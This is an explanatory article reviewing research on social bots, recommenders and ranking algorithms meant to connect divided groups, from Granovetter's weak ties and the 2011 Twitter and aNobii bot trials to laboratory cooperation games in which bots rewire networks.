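# Bots and algorithms that connect divided social groups, and their measured effects

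## What bridging between groups means and how its effects are measured

In the study of social networks, bridging means creating contact, exposure or agreement across groups that are otherwise separate. Researchers have tried to do this with social bots, which are automated accounts or players that act among people in a network, and by changing the algorithms that decide which posts a person sees. Many of the experiments concern Democrats and Republicans in the United States, where surveys since the 1970s have tracked how much the two parties' supporters dislike each other.

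### Why groups separate and what a tie between them does

A tie is a connection between two people, such as a friendship or a follow. People form ties mostly with others like themselves, a tendency that sociologists call homophily. McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Cook (2001), in *Birds of a Feather*, reviewed decades of evidence and found homophily in every kind of relationship, from marriage to appearing in public together. Race and ethnicity divide American networks most sharply. In a national survey in the 1980s, adults named the people with whom they discussed important matters. Of those who named two or more, only 8% named someone of another race.

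People associate mostly with others like themselves, partly because members of a large majority would mostly meet one another even by chance. McPherson and colleagues call this effect baseline homophily. They call any excess inbreeding homophily, which comes from segregated schools, clubs and workplaces as well as from personal preference. The excess can be large. American third-graders in one study had two thirds of the cross-race friendships that chance would predict, and middle-school pupils had a tenth. A bot that introduces strangers changes whom they can meet but not their preferences. Ties between dissimilar people also dissolve faster than others, so a link that a bot arranges between opponents may well be short-lived.

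In *The Strength of Weak Ties*, Granovetter (1973) explained why a few links between groups can matter more than their number suggests. He defined the strength of a tie by the time, emotional intensity, intimacy and mutual services involved, and assumed that the stronger the tie between two people, the more their circles of friends overlap. If Ana is close to both Ben and Carla, then Ben and Carla will probably meet through her and probably resemble each other, so a tie between them is likely to form. Granovetter assumed that it always does, to see what followed. A bridge is a tie that provides the only path between two points in a network. Ana and Ben's friendship cannot be a bridge, because a second path runs through Carla. A bridge must therefore be a weak tie, unless it joins two close friends who have no other close friends.

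In a large network, few ties are the only path between two people, but many weak ties are by far the shortest path, and Granovetter called these local bridges. A rumor passed to acquaintances reaches more people and travels further than one passed only to close friends, which reaches the same people two or three times. Granovetter had fairly good evidence for the underlying rule that two people with a close friend in common tend to know each other. In 90% of 651 diagrams of who chose whom, cases where one person was close to two strangers were rarer than chance would produce. He had very little direct evidence on how messages spread, because few studies had traced them from person to person.

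This is encouraging for anyone who builds bots, since a follow or a brief introduction is easy to arrange. But Granovetter's argument is about how far information and influence travel, not whether newly connected people will like each other. Ronald Burt, another American sociologist, studied the people who span the same gaps. In *Structural Holes* (1992) he argued that a broker between two unconnected groups hears news early from both and gains some control over what passes between them. Operators of software in that position gain the same control, and can use it to mediate or to manipulate.

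### Four things that go by one name

In this literature, "bridging" covers four things an automated agent can do. It can introduce people to each other, which creates contact. It can show people messages from the other side, which is exposure without contact. It can select content that people on both sides approve of, which gives existing agreement a larger audience. It can also take part in a conversation, either as a mediator between opponents or as a stand-in for an absent one. When a chatbot represents a typical member of the other group, researchers call the exchange synthetic contact. Success with one of the four kinds of bridging is weak evidence about the others.

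Bridging-based ranking orders content by approval from people who usually disagree, instead of by clicks or total votes. The technologist Aviv Ovadya argues for it in the Ash Center policy brief *Bridging-Based Ranking*. In Ovadya's account, feeds that rank by engagement give attention to divisive behavior, and people can turn attention into money and power, so the feed helps to determine which politicians and journalists succeed. Ranking by cross-group approval would reward the opposite behavior. Ovadya prefers it to reverse-chronological feeds, which favor whoever posts most, and to letting each user choose a ranking, which would still reward those who seek to divide. Ovadya answers the objection that platforms have no legitimate claim to decide what counts as good content by arguing that the affected users should decide democratically.

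In this account, much of the benefit would come from writers changing what they write. An experiment that alters the feeds of a few thousand readers gives writers almost no reason to do so, so it may understate the benefit of making the same change across a whole platform.

Community Notes, the program on X in which users attach corrections to posts, is the best-known bridging system. It uses matrix factorization, which models ratings using a few hidden numbers for each rater and each item. The system shows a note as helpful if its intercept, the part of its score that the raters' viewpoints do not explain, is high enough.

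Other rankings are also called "bridging" but measure something different. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) compared five altered feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X. One of them, Uprank Bridging, favored posts that a set of classifiers scored as compassionate, curious or well reasoned. Another, Diverse Approval, replaced political posts with ones that a language model judged valuable and interesting to both average Republicans and average Democrats. Uprank Bridging measures tone, while Diverse Approval measures predicted agreement, so a gently worded partisan post could score well on the first and poorly on the second.

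### Two predictions

Social scientists have two opposed expectations of how such systems will affect people. The theory of intergroup contact, which the psychologist Gordon Allport set out in 1954, holds that meeting members of another group under good conditions reduces prejudice, because getting to know particular people replaces the stereotype. Allport's conditions were equal status, common goals, cooperation and the support of authorities. The opposite expectation is a backfire effect, in which people exposed to the other side's position move further from it. The reasoning is that people who meet an opposing message feel their identity is under attack, rehearse their counterarguments and become surer of their views. In this field, much of the idea's influence comes from a Twitter bot study by Bail and colleagues.

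The two theories conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different events. Reading a stream of posts by the other party's politicians meets hardly any of Allport's conditions, so a backfire there would not refute him. But *What to do about polarization?* (2026), a systematic review of 89 articles, describes an unresolved practical dispute over whether to break up echo chambers or warn against cross-cutting exposure. Correcting factual errors is a separate case. *Ad-based social media interventions increase belief accuracy and generate pro-social opinions* covers 48 quasi-experiments with ads on contentious topics such as climate change and the 2020 election, and 46 had positive outcomes. People may accept a corrected fact more readily than an opponent's opinion.

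### What the surveys measure

Policy-position scales measure people's views on issues. Respondents rate how much they agree with statements about topics such as taxes or immigration, and researchers average the answers into a score from liberal to conservative. Depolarization on such a scale means that the two parties' average scores move closer together.

The feeling thermometer records how people feel about a group, from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey of US voters, defines ratings above 50 as favorable and warm, and 50 as neither warm nor cold. According to Good Authority's *Americans' views of the opposite party have declined even further* (2025), the average rating of the opposite party in interviews was 48 in 1978, 31 in 2016 and 26 in 2024. People who fill in the form themselves give ratings 6 to 8 points lower, presumably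 because no interviewer is listening.

Affective polarization is the gap between how warmly people feel toward their own party and toward the other. Someone who rates the two at 70 and 20 has a gap of 50. For countries with several parties, Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2024), in *Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization*, generalize this to

πᵢ = Σₚ sₚ (Aᵢ,own − Aᵢ,ₚ)

Here πᵢ is the score of respondent i, A is that person's thermometer ratings, the sum runs over every party p except the respondent's own, and sₚ is party p's share of those other parties' supporters. Averaging πᵢ over the respondents gives the country's figure. A gap can narrow because people warm to their opponents or because they cool toward their own side, so a careful study reports feelings toward each side separately.

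The thermometer has known weaknesses. Good Authority cautions that a low rating is not evidence of hatred, and that people who rate "the Republican Party" may be thinking of its leaders, not the Republicans they might meet on the street. Hartman and colleagues (2022) note in *Interventions to Reduce Animosity* that most studies never specify which they mean. Bots that introduce ordinary people to one another could therefore change feelings about neighbors that a question about parties would miss. A warmer rating also does not guarantee better conduct. *Uncommon and nonpartisan*, a study of antidemocratic attitudes, found an inconsistent relation between affective polarization and support for political violence or breaches of democratic norms, and on some items the least polarized respondents were the most permissive.

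Because studies use different scales, researchers often convert their results into standard deviation effects, which express a change as a share of the ordinary spread between people. A common measure, Cohen's d, is the difference between the treated and untreated averages divided by the standard deviation. In 1978 the standard deviation of the American party gap was 26.7 points, so a treatment that narrowed the gap by 2.7 points would have an effect of about 0.1. By convention, 0.2 counts as small and 0.8 as large. The conversion can obscure which attitudes changed. Stray and colleagues report a drop of 0.03 standard deviations in an index of polarization and a drop of 1.5 points in the thermometer gap. Both results come from the same experiment and they overlap, because the index includes the thermometer gap along with questions about social distance, meaning how close people would be willing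 to have a supporter of the other party in their lives.

### What random assignment adds

Suppose a bot sends people messages through the autumn of an election year, and by November they rate the other party two points lower. A before-and-after comparison cannot show whether the bot or the campaign caused the drop. If people are randomly assigned to get the bot or not, both groups live through the same campaign and, on average, differ only in the treatment. A control group is essential for measuring effects of the size common in this field, because ratings can shift that much on their own. In *Uncommon and nonpartisan*, thermometer-based measures moved by one or two points from month to month with no intervention.

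People randomly assigned to a treatment may not take it. Suppose researchers randomly invite 1,000 people to follow a bot, leave another 1,000 alone, and half of those invited accept. Comparing those who accepted with those who declined would bring back the problem of self-selection, because people who agree to follow a political opponent are unusual. The intention-to-treat effect is the difference between everyone invited and everyone not invited, so if the invited group ends up one point warmer, the effect of the offer is one point. The complier effect is the estimated effect on people who took up the treatment because of the offer. Here it is one point divided by one half, or two points, assuming the invitation changes nothing in people who decline it. A platform that wants to know what an optional feature would do for its users needs the intention-to-treat effect, while the complier effect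 is closer to a test of the theory.

Dropout can bias the comparison even when people are assigned to conditions at random. Stray and colleagues altered feeds with a browser extension that 17,095 people installed, and their analysis covers the 9,386 who kept it for at least a week and completed at least one survey. They found no sign that dropout rates differed between the altered and ordinary feeds, which protects the comparison, but the result describes people willing to keep such an extension. Networks add another difficulty. A bot that changes one player's ties also changes the ties of that player's neighbors, so experimenters who study whole networks often assign entire groups to one condition or the other.

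### How large is a large effect

Researchers usually compare these effects with the long rise of affective polarization in the United States. Boxell and colleagues estimate that the gap between Americans' ratings of their own party and the other party grew from 27.4 points in 1978 to 56.3 in 2020. A linear fit to their survey data rises by 0.56 points a year (95% confidence interval 0.37 to 0.75), which later researchers round to 0.6. Lower ratings of the other party account for all of the increase. The benchmark is specific to the United States, since over roughly the same four decades the gap shrank in six of the study's twelve countries, including Germany and Sweden.

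By this measure, the 1.5 points that Stray and colleagues found equal about two and a half years of the trend. Brief treatments often have larger effects at first. *Why Depolarization is Hard* (Holliday, Lelkes and Westwood, 2025) combined 77 treatments from 25 published studies and found an average reduction in partisan animosity of 5.4 points on a 101-point scale, or nearly ten years' worth. However, this comparison overstates the treatments' benefit, because the historical rise has lasted and the average treatment effect fades within two weeks. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) also found a large immediate effect, but most of it had faded after a week, leaving a Cohen's d of 0.11 in one study and 0.15 in another.

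Holliday and colleagues then ran two large experiments to test whether more treatment would help. Giving people several treatments in one sitting, or repeating them later as "booster shots", did not produce substantially larger or longer-lasting reductions. They concluded that such treatments are useful for studying the psychology of polarization but cannot reduce conflict across a society by themselves, and that lasting change probably requires different behavior from political elites and different incentives. The sociologist Turgut Keskintürk (2025) goes further in *Experiments Can't Reduce Partisan Animosity*, arguing that a one-off treatment mostly brings certain considerations to mind briefly and leaves the settled attitude unchanged.

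That criticism applies most to single conversations with a chatbot, which closely resemble the treatments in the meta-analysis. An altered feed continues after the first day, and a new social tie may too. Stray and colleagues argue that the effect of their altered feeds could last because a platform could run the ranking indefinitely. The failure of the booster shots is some evidence against this, though a few repeated doses are a poor model of six months with a different feed.

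## Field trials of bots that introduce strangers to each other

The earliest field trials of bridging bots focused on creating ties between strangers. Two ran in 2011, one on Twitter and one on aNobii, a social network for book lovers. Both used scripts far simpler than today's language models, and neither measured people's attitudes toward other groups.

### Nine bots on Twitter

The Twitter trial grew out of a contest held in February 2011 by the Web Ecology Project, an independent group that studied social media. Three teams built bots to win the attention of 500 Twitter users who knew nothing about the contest. A team scored one point for each target who followed its bot and three for each tweet in which a target mentioned it. The winning bot, "James M. Titus", blogged cat photos, asked people random questions and answered replies with stock phrases. It drew 198 mentions, compared with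 28 and 17 for the other two bots. In *Socialbots* by Hwang, Pearce and Nanis, two of its makers thought that Twitter's very short messages made a bot's oddness easy to explain away. Grossman (2012), in *Experiments with Socialbots*, objected that the teams were really experimenting on people.

Tim Hwang, who ran the contest, then founded the Pacific Social Architecting Corporation with two colleagues. They hoped swarms of bots could one day "heal broken connections between infighting social groups". According to CIOL's *twitter bots create social links*, they divided 2,700 Twitter users at random into nine target groups of 300 and tracked them for 54 days. No bots were active for the first 33 days. For the next 21, one bot per group retweeted messages and introduced people by replying to one user and mentioning another in the same tweet.

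New follows within the groups rose by 43% compared with the period without bots. Hwang and colleagues add that one bot more than tripled the usual rate. *Bots can shape social interaction* (Lebkowsky, 2012) quotes the company describing its results as the first successful attempts to shape online communities automatically. The trade publication MediaPost reported that each bot gained about 62 followers, of whom only about 16 belonged to its target group of 300.

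### How much of the rise the bots can explain

Mitter, Wagner and Strohmaier (2013), in *Understanding The Impact Of Socialbot Attacks In Online Social Networks*, obtained the company's data and checked what had happened before each new tie. They set aside ties between people who had already interacted directly, for instance by exchanging tweets. For the rest, they looked for a human or bot that had in some way recommended one person to the other. They used a broad definition, under which a bot had made a recommendation if it had named both people in one tweet, or even just if one person followed the bot and the bot followed the other.

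| New ties per day, all nine groups together | 33 days without bots | First 21 days with bots | Longer period with bots |
|---|---|---|---|
| All new ties | 5.49 | 7.62 | 6.76 |
| After direct interaction | 2.12 | 2.71 | 2.55 |
| Remaining ties | 3.36 | 4.91 | 4.21 |
| – after a person's recommendation only | 1.49 | 1.81 | 1.46 |
| – after a bot's recommendation only | 0 | 0.33 | 0.49 |
| – after both | 0 | 0.29 | 0.49 |
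| – no visible cause | 1.88 | 2.48 | 1.79 |

The remaining ties rose from 3.36 to 4.91 a day, an increase of 1.55. Of the ties formed each day, 0.33 followed a bot's recommendation alone, and 0.29 followed both a bot's and a person's. On this measure, the bots can account for at most 0.62 of the extra 1.55, or 40%, and less if some people would have acted on the human recommendation anyway. Ties with no visible cause rose by 0.60 a day. Over three weeks, 0.62 ties a day comes to 13 ties among 2,700 people.

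The method may also miss some of the bots' influence. If a bot introduced two people who then talked and followed each other, the tie would count as direct interaction, and ties of that kind rose too. The results favor the bots more over the longer period, which runs to the end of the available data. In that period, almost 1 tie a day followed a bot's recommendation, which is more than the total rise of 0.85 compared with the period without bots. Perhaps bots need time to work, or perhaps the method credited them with ties that would have formed anyway. Mitter and colleagues found no evidence that the bots caused the sharp rise in the first 21 days.

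These data can't establish whether the bots caused the 43% rise, because the trial had no control group. Users were randomly assigned to different bots, but every user met one, so the 43% comes from a comparison with the control period before the bots became active. A big news story in those three weeks could have produced the same rise. Leaving a few of the groups without a bot would have guarded against this. Twitter's own suggestions of whom to follow could also have caused the rise, and Mitter and colleagues had no record of them.

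The bot that tripled its group's growth is even weaker evidence. At the old rate, an average group would have formed about 13 ties in three weeks, so a few sociable people could change a group's figure a great deal, and the best of nine groups will look impressive partly by luck. The trial also did not test whether bots could help infighting groups. Each bot linked people within a single target group, and the published results do not show whether those people came from otherwise separate communities.

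### A blank profile on a book site

The aNobii bot became popular by accident. *People are Strange when you're a Stranger* (Aiello, Deplano and colleagues, 2014) describes an automated account, lajello, that had an empty profile and was used to collect data from the site. In July 2010 aNobii changed its settings so that every visit left a trace in the visited user's guestbook. The bot visited everyone it could reach about twice a month, and people began writing to it. It received 2,435 public messages from 1,263 users. Only one account on the site, a well-known writer's, received messages from more people. When the researchers stopped the visits for about seven months, the messages almost stopped.

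In November 2011 they used this popularity to test whether the bot could persuade people to form ties. They listed the Italian users who had written on the bot's page, whom they called followers, and an equal number of Italian users who had not. For a random half of the combined list, a machine-learning classifier chose a contact to suggest, based on shared contacts, similar libraries and common groups, among other things. The other half were suggested a contact picked at random. The researchers also sent some of the suggested contacts the reverse suggestion. The bot posted about 3,000 suggestions overnight.

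Within 36 hours, 361 users had created at least one new tie, and 52% of them had followed the bot's suggestion. Aiello and colleagues call this a 52% success rate, but it excludes users who created no new ties. About 190 of the 3,000 suggestions succeeded, or roughly 6%. The rate might have been higher if the site's administrators had not soon suspended the account and deleted its messages.

Suggestions from the recommender worked much better on followers than on non-followers. Aiello and colleagues took this as a sign that familiarity with the bot made it more persuasive. But the followers were people who had chosen to write to a stranger with an empty profile, so they may just have been more sociable. The comparison between recommended and random contacts is sounder, because users received one or the other at random. Recommended contacts succeeded at least twice as often. Random contacts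 made up about two fifths of the suggestions and 11% of the successes, or about 20 ties from 1,200 attempts. Though few, these ties are the trial's best evidence that a bot can cause people to connect, since hardly anyone would have chosen the same random stranger unprompted.

The recommender considered only the contacts of a user's contacts, so it did not join distant groups. A tie to one of these people closes a triangle and therefore cannot be a bridge in Granovetter's sense. The random suggestions had no such limit, but people mostly ignored them.

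Users also disagreed fiercely about the bot itself. Many took it for a person, and some wrote that they felt watched. After the suggestions went out, supporters founded a group whose name means "Hands off lajello", which reached 102 members, and critics founded one against its unrequested advice, which reached 72. Of the ties among members of the two groups, 74% were within the same group, compared with 52% when links between the same people were randomly rewired. Aiello and colleagues conclude that the bot exposed an existing division. But people may instead have joined whichever group their friends had joined, which would produce the same pattern without any earlier disagreement.

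Both trials used canned or randomly assembled messages. A present-day AI agent could read two strangers' posts and explain why they might get along, but neither trial shows how much that would help. Newer field research with bots does not necessarily show this either. For example, *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (2026), conducted on Reddit, concerns influence rather than introductions.

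### What the platforms' own recommenders do

Platforms were already introducing people on a far larger scale before 2011. Twitter launched "Who to Follow" in July 2010, and *WTF*, a paper by its engineers Gupta, Goel and colleagues, reports that the service created millions of connections a day. *The Effect of Recommendations on Network Structure* (Su, Sharma and Goel, 2016) compares the four weeks before the launch with the four weeks after it. New follows rose 22%, from 7.7 million to 9.5 million a day. Like Pacific Social's, this is a before-and-after comparison, but it is more convincing because the jump was abrupt and coincided with a week-long rollout, and Twitter released no other major product at the time. Some of the new ties might still have formed later without the feature.

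The gains went disproportionately to people who were already popular. Accounts with at least 100,000 followers gained new followers about 50% faster than before, while the growth of accounts with fewer than 10,000 sped up by roughly 15%. Su, Sharma and Goel trace this partly to how such systems find candidates. In a simplified model, the recommender starts at a user, moves to a random account that the user follows, and then to a random account that this one follows. In a random network with a given number of ties per person, the chance that it lands on account j is approximately

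P(j) ≈ dⱼ / E

where dⱼ is the number of j's followers and E is the number of ties in the whole network. Everyone is thus recommended in proportion to their following, which adds about the same percentage to each account. But popular accounts grow more slowly in percentage terms to begin with. Suppose the recommender adds 0.05% a day to everyone. An account that was growing by 0.1% a day then grows half as fast again, while one growing by 0.3% speeds up by only a sixth. Users are also much more likely to accept a suggestion to follow someone famous.

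A tie to a celebrity can expose someone to another group but gives little contact with it. With the recommender, the share of new follows that the other person eventually returned fell from 38% to 36%. The share that closed at least one triangle, by linking people who already had a connection in common, rose from 72% to 75%. Most people were already choosing friends of friends, and the recommender reinforced the habit. Facebook's "People You May Know" had a similar but larger effect when it appeared in March 2008. In *Identifying Platform Effects in Social Media Data*, Malik and Pfeffer used data from the site's New Orleans network to estimate that the feature nearly doubled the number of friendships added each day, and that each new friendship closed 63% more triangles.

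Recommenders tend to suggest people with shared contacts because users are more willing to accept them. *Socialbots*, by Yazan Boshmaf and colleagues, describes a Facebook trial in which 102 bots sent 8,570 friend requests and people accepted 3,055 of them. Acceptance reached as much as 80% where the person and the bot had friends in common. A bot that tries to link two groups with no friends in common lacks that advantage.

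In 2016, Twitter ran a randomized trial of more varied account suggestions. *An Experimental Study of Structural Diversity in Social Networks* (Su, Kamath and colleagues, 2019) reports the results for about 500,000 new users. Some saw 20 suggested accounts from a single cluster, meaning accounts with overlapping followers, while others saw 20 from two or three clusters. A control group saw Twitter's usual list. The suggestions clearly changed the networks of users who followed all 20, but these were only about 2% of the total. Among them, the accounts followed by people in the single-cluster condition were 64% more similar to one another than those in the three-cluster condition, and the difference persisted. People with more varied networks were no more likely to be using Twitter three months later, and they did not post or like more.

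Ordinary Twitter users with varied networks tend to stay longer, but the experiment did not show that variety keeps people on the site. Offering variety did not drive users away either, which is mildly encouraging for bridging. The result is weak evidence about contact between divided groups, however, because the clusters might be a user's colleagues and relatives. Users also qualified only if Twitter could already find them candidates in three separate clusters. This mostly excluded people whose known contacts all belonged to one circle, who are the people most important for a bridging system to reach.

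Between 2015 and 2019, LinkedIn randomly varied the contact suggestions that more than 20 million members received, so that some formed more ties with people who shared few of their connections. It measured whether members later took jobs at companies where their new contacts already worked. The chance of such a move rose with the number of shared connections up to about ten and then fell. Simple correlations misleadingly favored strong ties, because people's careers and their networks shape each other. The experiment supports Granovetter's argument that weak ties bring people new information, though complete strangers were less useful than people with some shared connections.

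That finding may not carry over to friendship or politics. *Measuring Social Media Network Effects* (2025) used choices made by 19,923 American users to measure how much they valued particular connections. Weaker ties were worth more on LinkedIn and X, and stronger ties were worth more on Facebook and Instagram.

More ties online can also mean less contact elsewhere. *Socializing Alone* (Enikolopov, Petrova and colleagues, 2026) used an early dispute between Facebook and Google over user data. The dispute left lasting differences between American counties in how often people's Facebook ties were with others like themselves. Where such ties were more common, people spent more time on Facebook and went less often to bars, restaurants and live sports events. This is a reason to judge recommenders by more than the number of new ties they create, although the study did not test one.

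Even a randomized trial of a recommender can give misleading results, because one user's new tie changes which friends of friends the system can suggest to others. *Delayed and Indirect Impacts of Link Recommendations* (2023) examines these indirect effects. Researchers can also study them by simulating a whole network.

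## Laboratory games in which bots make and break ties

In laboratory games, researchers can assign whole groups to play with or without bots and then measure how people treat each other after their ties change. The field trials of 2011 did not do this. In this section, bridging means contact. The bots offered people a chance to connect, but the most successful ones offered a chance to disconnect instead.

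### The game and why cooperation decays

The main experiment is by Shirado and Christakis (2020), in *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*. They recruited 1,024 people online and divided them into 64 groups of 16. Each group played a public goods game, in which players decide whether to pay for something that benefits others. In the network version, the beneficiaries are a player's direct neighbors. Everyone started with $1. In each round a player could cooperate, paying 5 cents per neighbor so that each neighbor gained 10 cents, or defect, paying nothing. In one round, player i therefore earned, in cents,

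uᵢ = 10 Σⱼ cⱼ − 5 kᵢ cᵢ

Here kᵢ is the number of i's neighbors, cᵢ is 1 if i cooperates and 0 if i defects, and the sum runs over those neighbors. A player with four neighbors, three of whom cooperate, earns 30 cents by defecting and 10 by cooperating. Defecting pays better whatever the neighbors do, but this player earns 20 cents a round if everyone cooperates, and nobody earns anything if everyone defects.

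Cooperation in these games usually starts fairly high and then declines, as *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) notes in its review of earlier work. A common explanation is that people are conditional cooperators, who give when others give and hold back when others do, so a few defectors can start a decline that spreads through their neighbors. A simulation in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) fits this explanation. Simulated players who cooperated conditionally cut their contributions from 48% of their money to 7%, much as people do, while players who learned only from their own earnings hardly changed theirs.

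In the network game, players had to make the same choice toward all their neighbors, so they could not stop paying for one defector without also stopping payments to the cooperators, unless they cut the tie. After each round, the software picked 5% of all pairs, about six, and let one player in each pair form a tie if none existed or break it if one did. That player knew whether the other had cooperated in the last round and did not need the other's consent.

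### What the bots offered

In most conditions each player also had one bot among their neighbors, and nearly all the bots always cooperated. Some bots gave their human neighbor one extra chance to make or break a tie with another person, and the neighbor could decline. Shirado and Christakis varied which ties the bots offered to make or break, with eight groups in each condition. The game lasted 30 rounds, and players did not know when it would end.

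| What the bots offered | Players cooperating in the first round | Players cooperating in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| No bots | 65.1% | 36.4% |
| A tie to make or break, chosen at random | 67.2% | 68.1% |
| A new tie to someone who had cooperated | 69.9% | 31.7% |
| A way to cut a tie to someone who had defected | 60.4% | 79.4% |

Bots that cooperated but offered no ties made no material difference, and neither did bots that copied their neighbor's previous move. Random offers of ties kept cooperation steady, probably because players could see how the other person had behaved and used the extra chances to choose their partners.

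The groups with the separating bots started less than 5 points below the groups without bots and finished 43 points above them. They happened to start lowest of all the conditions, which left them the most room to rise, but the uneven start cannot explain the result. Each condition had only eight groups.

The evidence that introductions did harm is weaker. Shirado and Christakis write that this strategy considerably diminished cooperation, but cooperation also fell in groups without bots. Their regression implies that a player's odds of cooperating fell by about 12% a round with the introducing bots and about 13% a round with no bots. The introductions did not stop the usual decline, but there is little sign that they sped it up.

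### Why connecting failed and separating worked

Shirado and Christakis attribute the difference to the share of cooperators around each player. Players were more likely to cooperate when a larger share of their neighbors had done so, and less likely when they had more neighbors in total. The effect of having more neighbors makes sense, since each one adds 5 cents to the cost of cooperating.

If a player has five neighbors and three of them cooperate, the share of cooperators is 60%. Cutting a tie to one defector raises the share to 75% and makes cooperating cheaper, while adding a new cooperator raises it only to 67% and makes cooperating more expensive. By Shirado and Christakis's estimate, an added cooperator barely changes the chance that the player will cooperate, so introducing a defector to a cooperator does little to reform the defector. It can hurt the cooperator more than it helps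 the defector. If the cooperator also started with three cooperators among five neighbors, that share falls to 50%, and the cooperator pays 5 cents a round for the new tie and gets nothing in return, which is a reason to stop cooperating.

Neighbors were not randomly assigned, so this analysis alone cannot show that they caused people's choices. People who cooperate may attract other cooperators. However, the randomized comparison between types of bot also suggests that neighbors affected choices.

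Only the groups with separating bots had cooperators who formed clusters and gradually came to earn more than defectors. Shirado and Christakis call this a decentralized form of ostracism, because each player decided whom to drop. Some players who had at first exploited others began to cooperate. The average number of ties fell at first but matched the level in groups without bots by the last round, though a few players may still have been cut off.

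### Visible bots and a single bot

In those conditions the players did not know that any of their neighbors were bots, which raises an ethical question. In eight more groups, Shirado and Christakis told players which neighbors were bots and which offers came from them. The separating strategy still worked. They tested disclosure only with that strategy, so the result does not show how people would respond if a bot they knew to be a bot suggested they befriend someone.

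Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation*, also found that knowing about a bot made little difference. Their 236 participants played in groups of three people and one scripted bot, which the researchers labeled either "human" or "AI". Any effect of the label on contributions was smaller than 5 tokens out of 100. But players saw only the group's total, so they could not tell what the bot had done. Players in the network game could see each neighbor's choice, so Shirado and Christakis's experiment was the more demanding test.

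The last eight groups in the 2020 experiment each had one bot that followed a mixed strategy and had five ties, about as many as an average player. If a neighbor defected, the bot dropped that neighbor and connected to a cooperator instead. If a neighbor cooperated but was linked to a defector, the bot offered the neighbor a chance to cut that tie. If a neighbor and everyone connected to that neighbor cooperated, the bot offered to introduce the neighbor to another cooperator.

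Cooperation was clearly higher with the single bot than in groups without a bot, though the comparison groups came from the earlier experiment, so this result is somewhat less secure than a fresh randomized comparison. Over time the bot moved to the edge of the network, and more than half its interventions became introductions, which had failed when bots did nothing else. Unlike those bots, this one removed ties to defectors before adding new ones, and it introduced cooperators only to each other. The result therefore shows that introductions can be useful within a cooperative cluster, but it is no evidence that they can reconcile cooperators with defectors.

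### A planner trained by reinforcement learning

A later system reportedly came closer to achieving reconciliation. In a 2023 article in *Nature Human Behaviour*, McKee and colleagues trained a "social planner" by deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) reports that the method supported cooperation by recommending changes to social connections. The planner was reportedly conciliatory toward defectors, which seems to contradict the 2020 result.

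Shirado and Christakis's own analysis suggests how both could be true. A defector with five neighbors who gains one cooperator is in nearly the same position as before. A defector who ends up with only two neighbors, both cooperators, is in the kind of small, entirely cooperative neighborhood where their model predicts the most cooperation. On this account, a planner that both cuts and creates ties has the advantage because it controls the whole neighborhood and can put a defector in that position, while a bot that only adds ties cannot. The cooperators would still pay 5 cents a round for their new neighbor until that person changed, so the approach depends on the change coming fairly soon.

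Such control reduces transparency. The 2020 bots followed short rules that anyone could check, but it may be impossible to say why a trained neural network separated two people. In *Deep mechanism design*, a review of machine learning used to design social and economic rules, Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) expect that more powerful systems may shape social networks more effectively, but warn that opaque algorithms could have undesirable side effects, such as polarized opinions.

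### Bots that take part in the group

Bots can also help a group without changing its ties. An earlier experiment, *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments* (Shirado and Christakis, 2017), had 4,000 people play a game in which each of 20 connected players tried to choose a color different from all their neighbors' colors. Groups often got stuck when no single player could improve things by changing color. In some groups, three bots took the places of people. Groups did best when the bots picked a color at random 10% of the time and held the best-connected positions. These groups had a median solution time of 103 seconds, compared with 232 for groups of people alone. This was the only one of nine combinations of randomness and position with a clear benefit. Because no player gains by letting others down, the game tests whether people can coordinate,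 not whether opponents can cooperate.

Newer experiments use language models as group members. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) paired players at random for 40 rounds and had them describe the same abstract shape. Bridging here means agreeing on a common way to describe it. When agents made up 12.5% of the group, the final descriptions were 8% more similar than in a group of people alone. When agents made up one third, the descriptions were 23% less similar, because neither side fully adapted to the other. At three quarters, agreement recovered, but around the agents' way of describing the shape. Descriptions led by people used words such as "rabbit" and "sit", and those led by agents used words such as "triangle" and "square".

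The 12.5% condition had only three agents and, by implication, 21 people, so very little data supports the benefit of a small share of agents. The share of bots also matters in mathematical models, such as the one in *Unbiased third-party bots lead to a tradeoff between cooperation and social payoffs* (2024).

People's willingness to cooperate also depends on how an agent behaves. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (2026), Wang, Song and colleagues had 1,152 people play prisoner's dilemmas, two-player games with the same temptation to defect. Some played with other people and some with language-model agents, which they knew were machines. Partners exchanged messages before each round. The "fair" agents gave slight priority to their own interests and sometimes broke promises, yet people cooperated with them about as much as with other people. People cooperated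 significantly less with agents that always cooperated. This resembles the failure of the always-cooperating bots in the network game and suggests that people take advantage of a partner who never objects.

None of these agents arranged ties between people, and groups of language models cannot easily replace people in tests of agents that do. Han, Battu and colleagues (2025), in *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among large language model agents*, note that people cooperate more in fixed networks than when partners keep changing, while language models tend to cooperate less. In the benchmark mentioned above, only one of twelve models reproduced the decline seen in people's contributions. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, found that OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, cooperated in 20 of 100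 one-off public goods games, compared with 96 for the simpler GPT-4o. In repeated games with two of each model, cooperation settled below half. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning still cooperated in 93 of 100 one-off games, so the result of a simulated test could depend on the choice of model.

### Cooperators and defectors are not social groups

In the network game, a defector is anyone who withheld money in the previous round. Defectors can cooperate in the next round, and losing ties gives them a reason to. A Democrat whose Republican neighbors cut their ties has no comparable way to regain them except by changing party. Applying the same separating strategy to political or ethnic groups would just increase homophily. Shirado and Christakis caution that bots producing tightly knit clusters might strengthen groupthink and echo chambers. Their players were also anonymous, could not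 talk, and met for about 24 minutes.

Igwe and Durrheim (2024), in *Using artificial agents to nudge outgroup altruism and reduce ingroup favoritism*, studied bots in named groups with artificial boundaries. They assigned South African students at random to two groups of four players, but told them that the groups reflected how they had estimated the number of dots in a picture. Each player gave away one token per round, and hidden bots filled some of the places in the groups.

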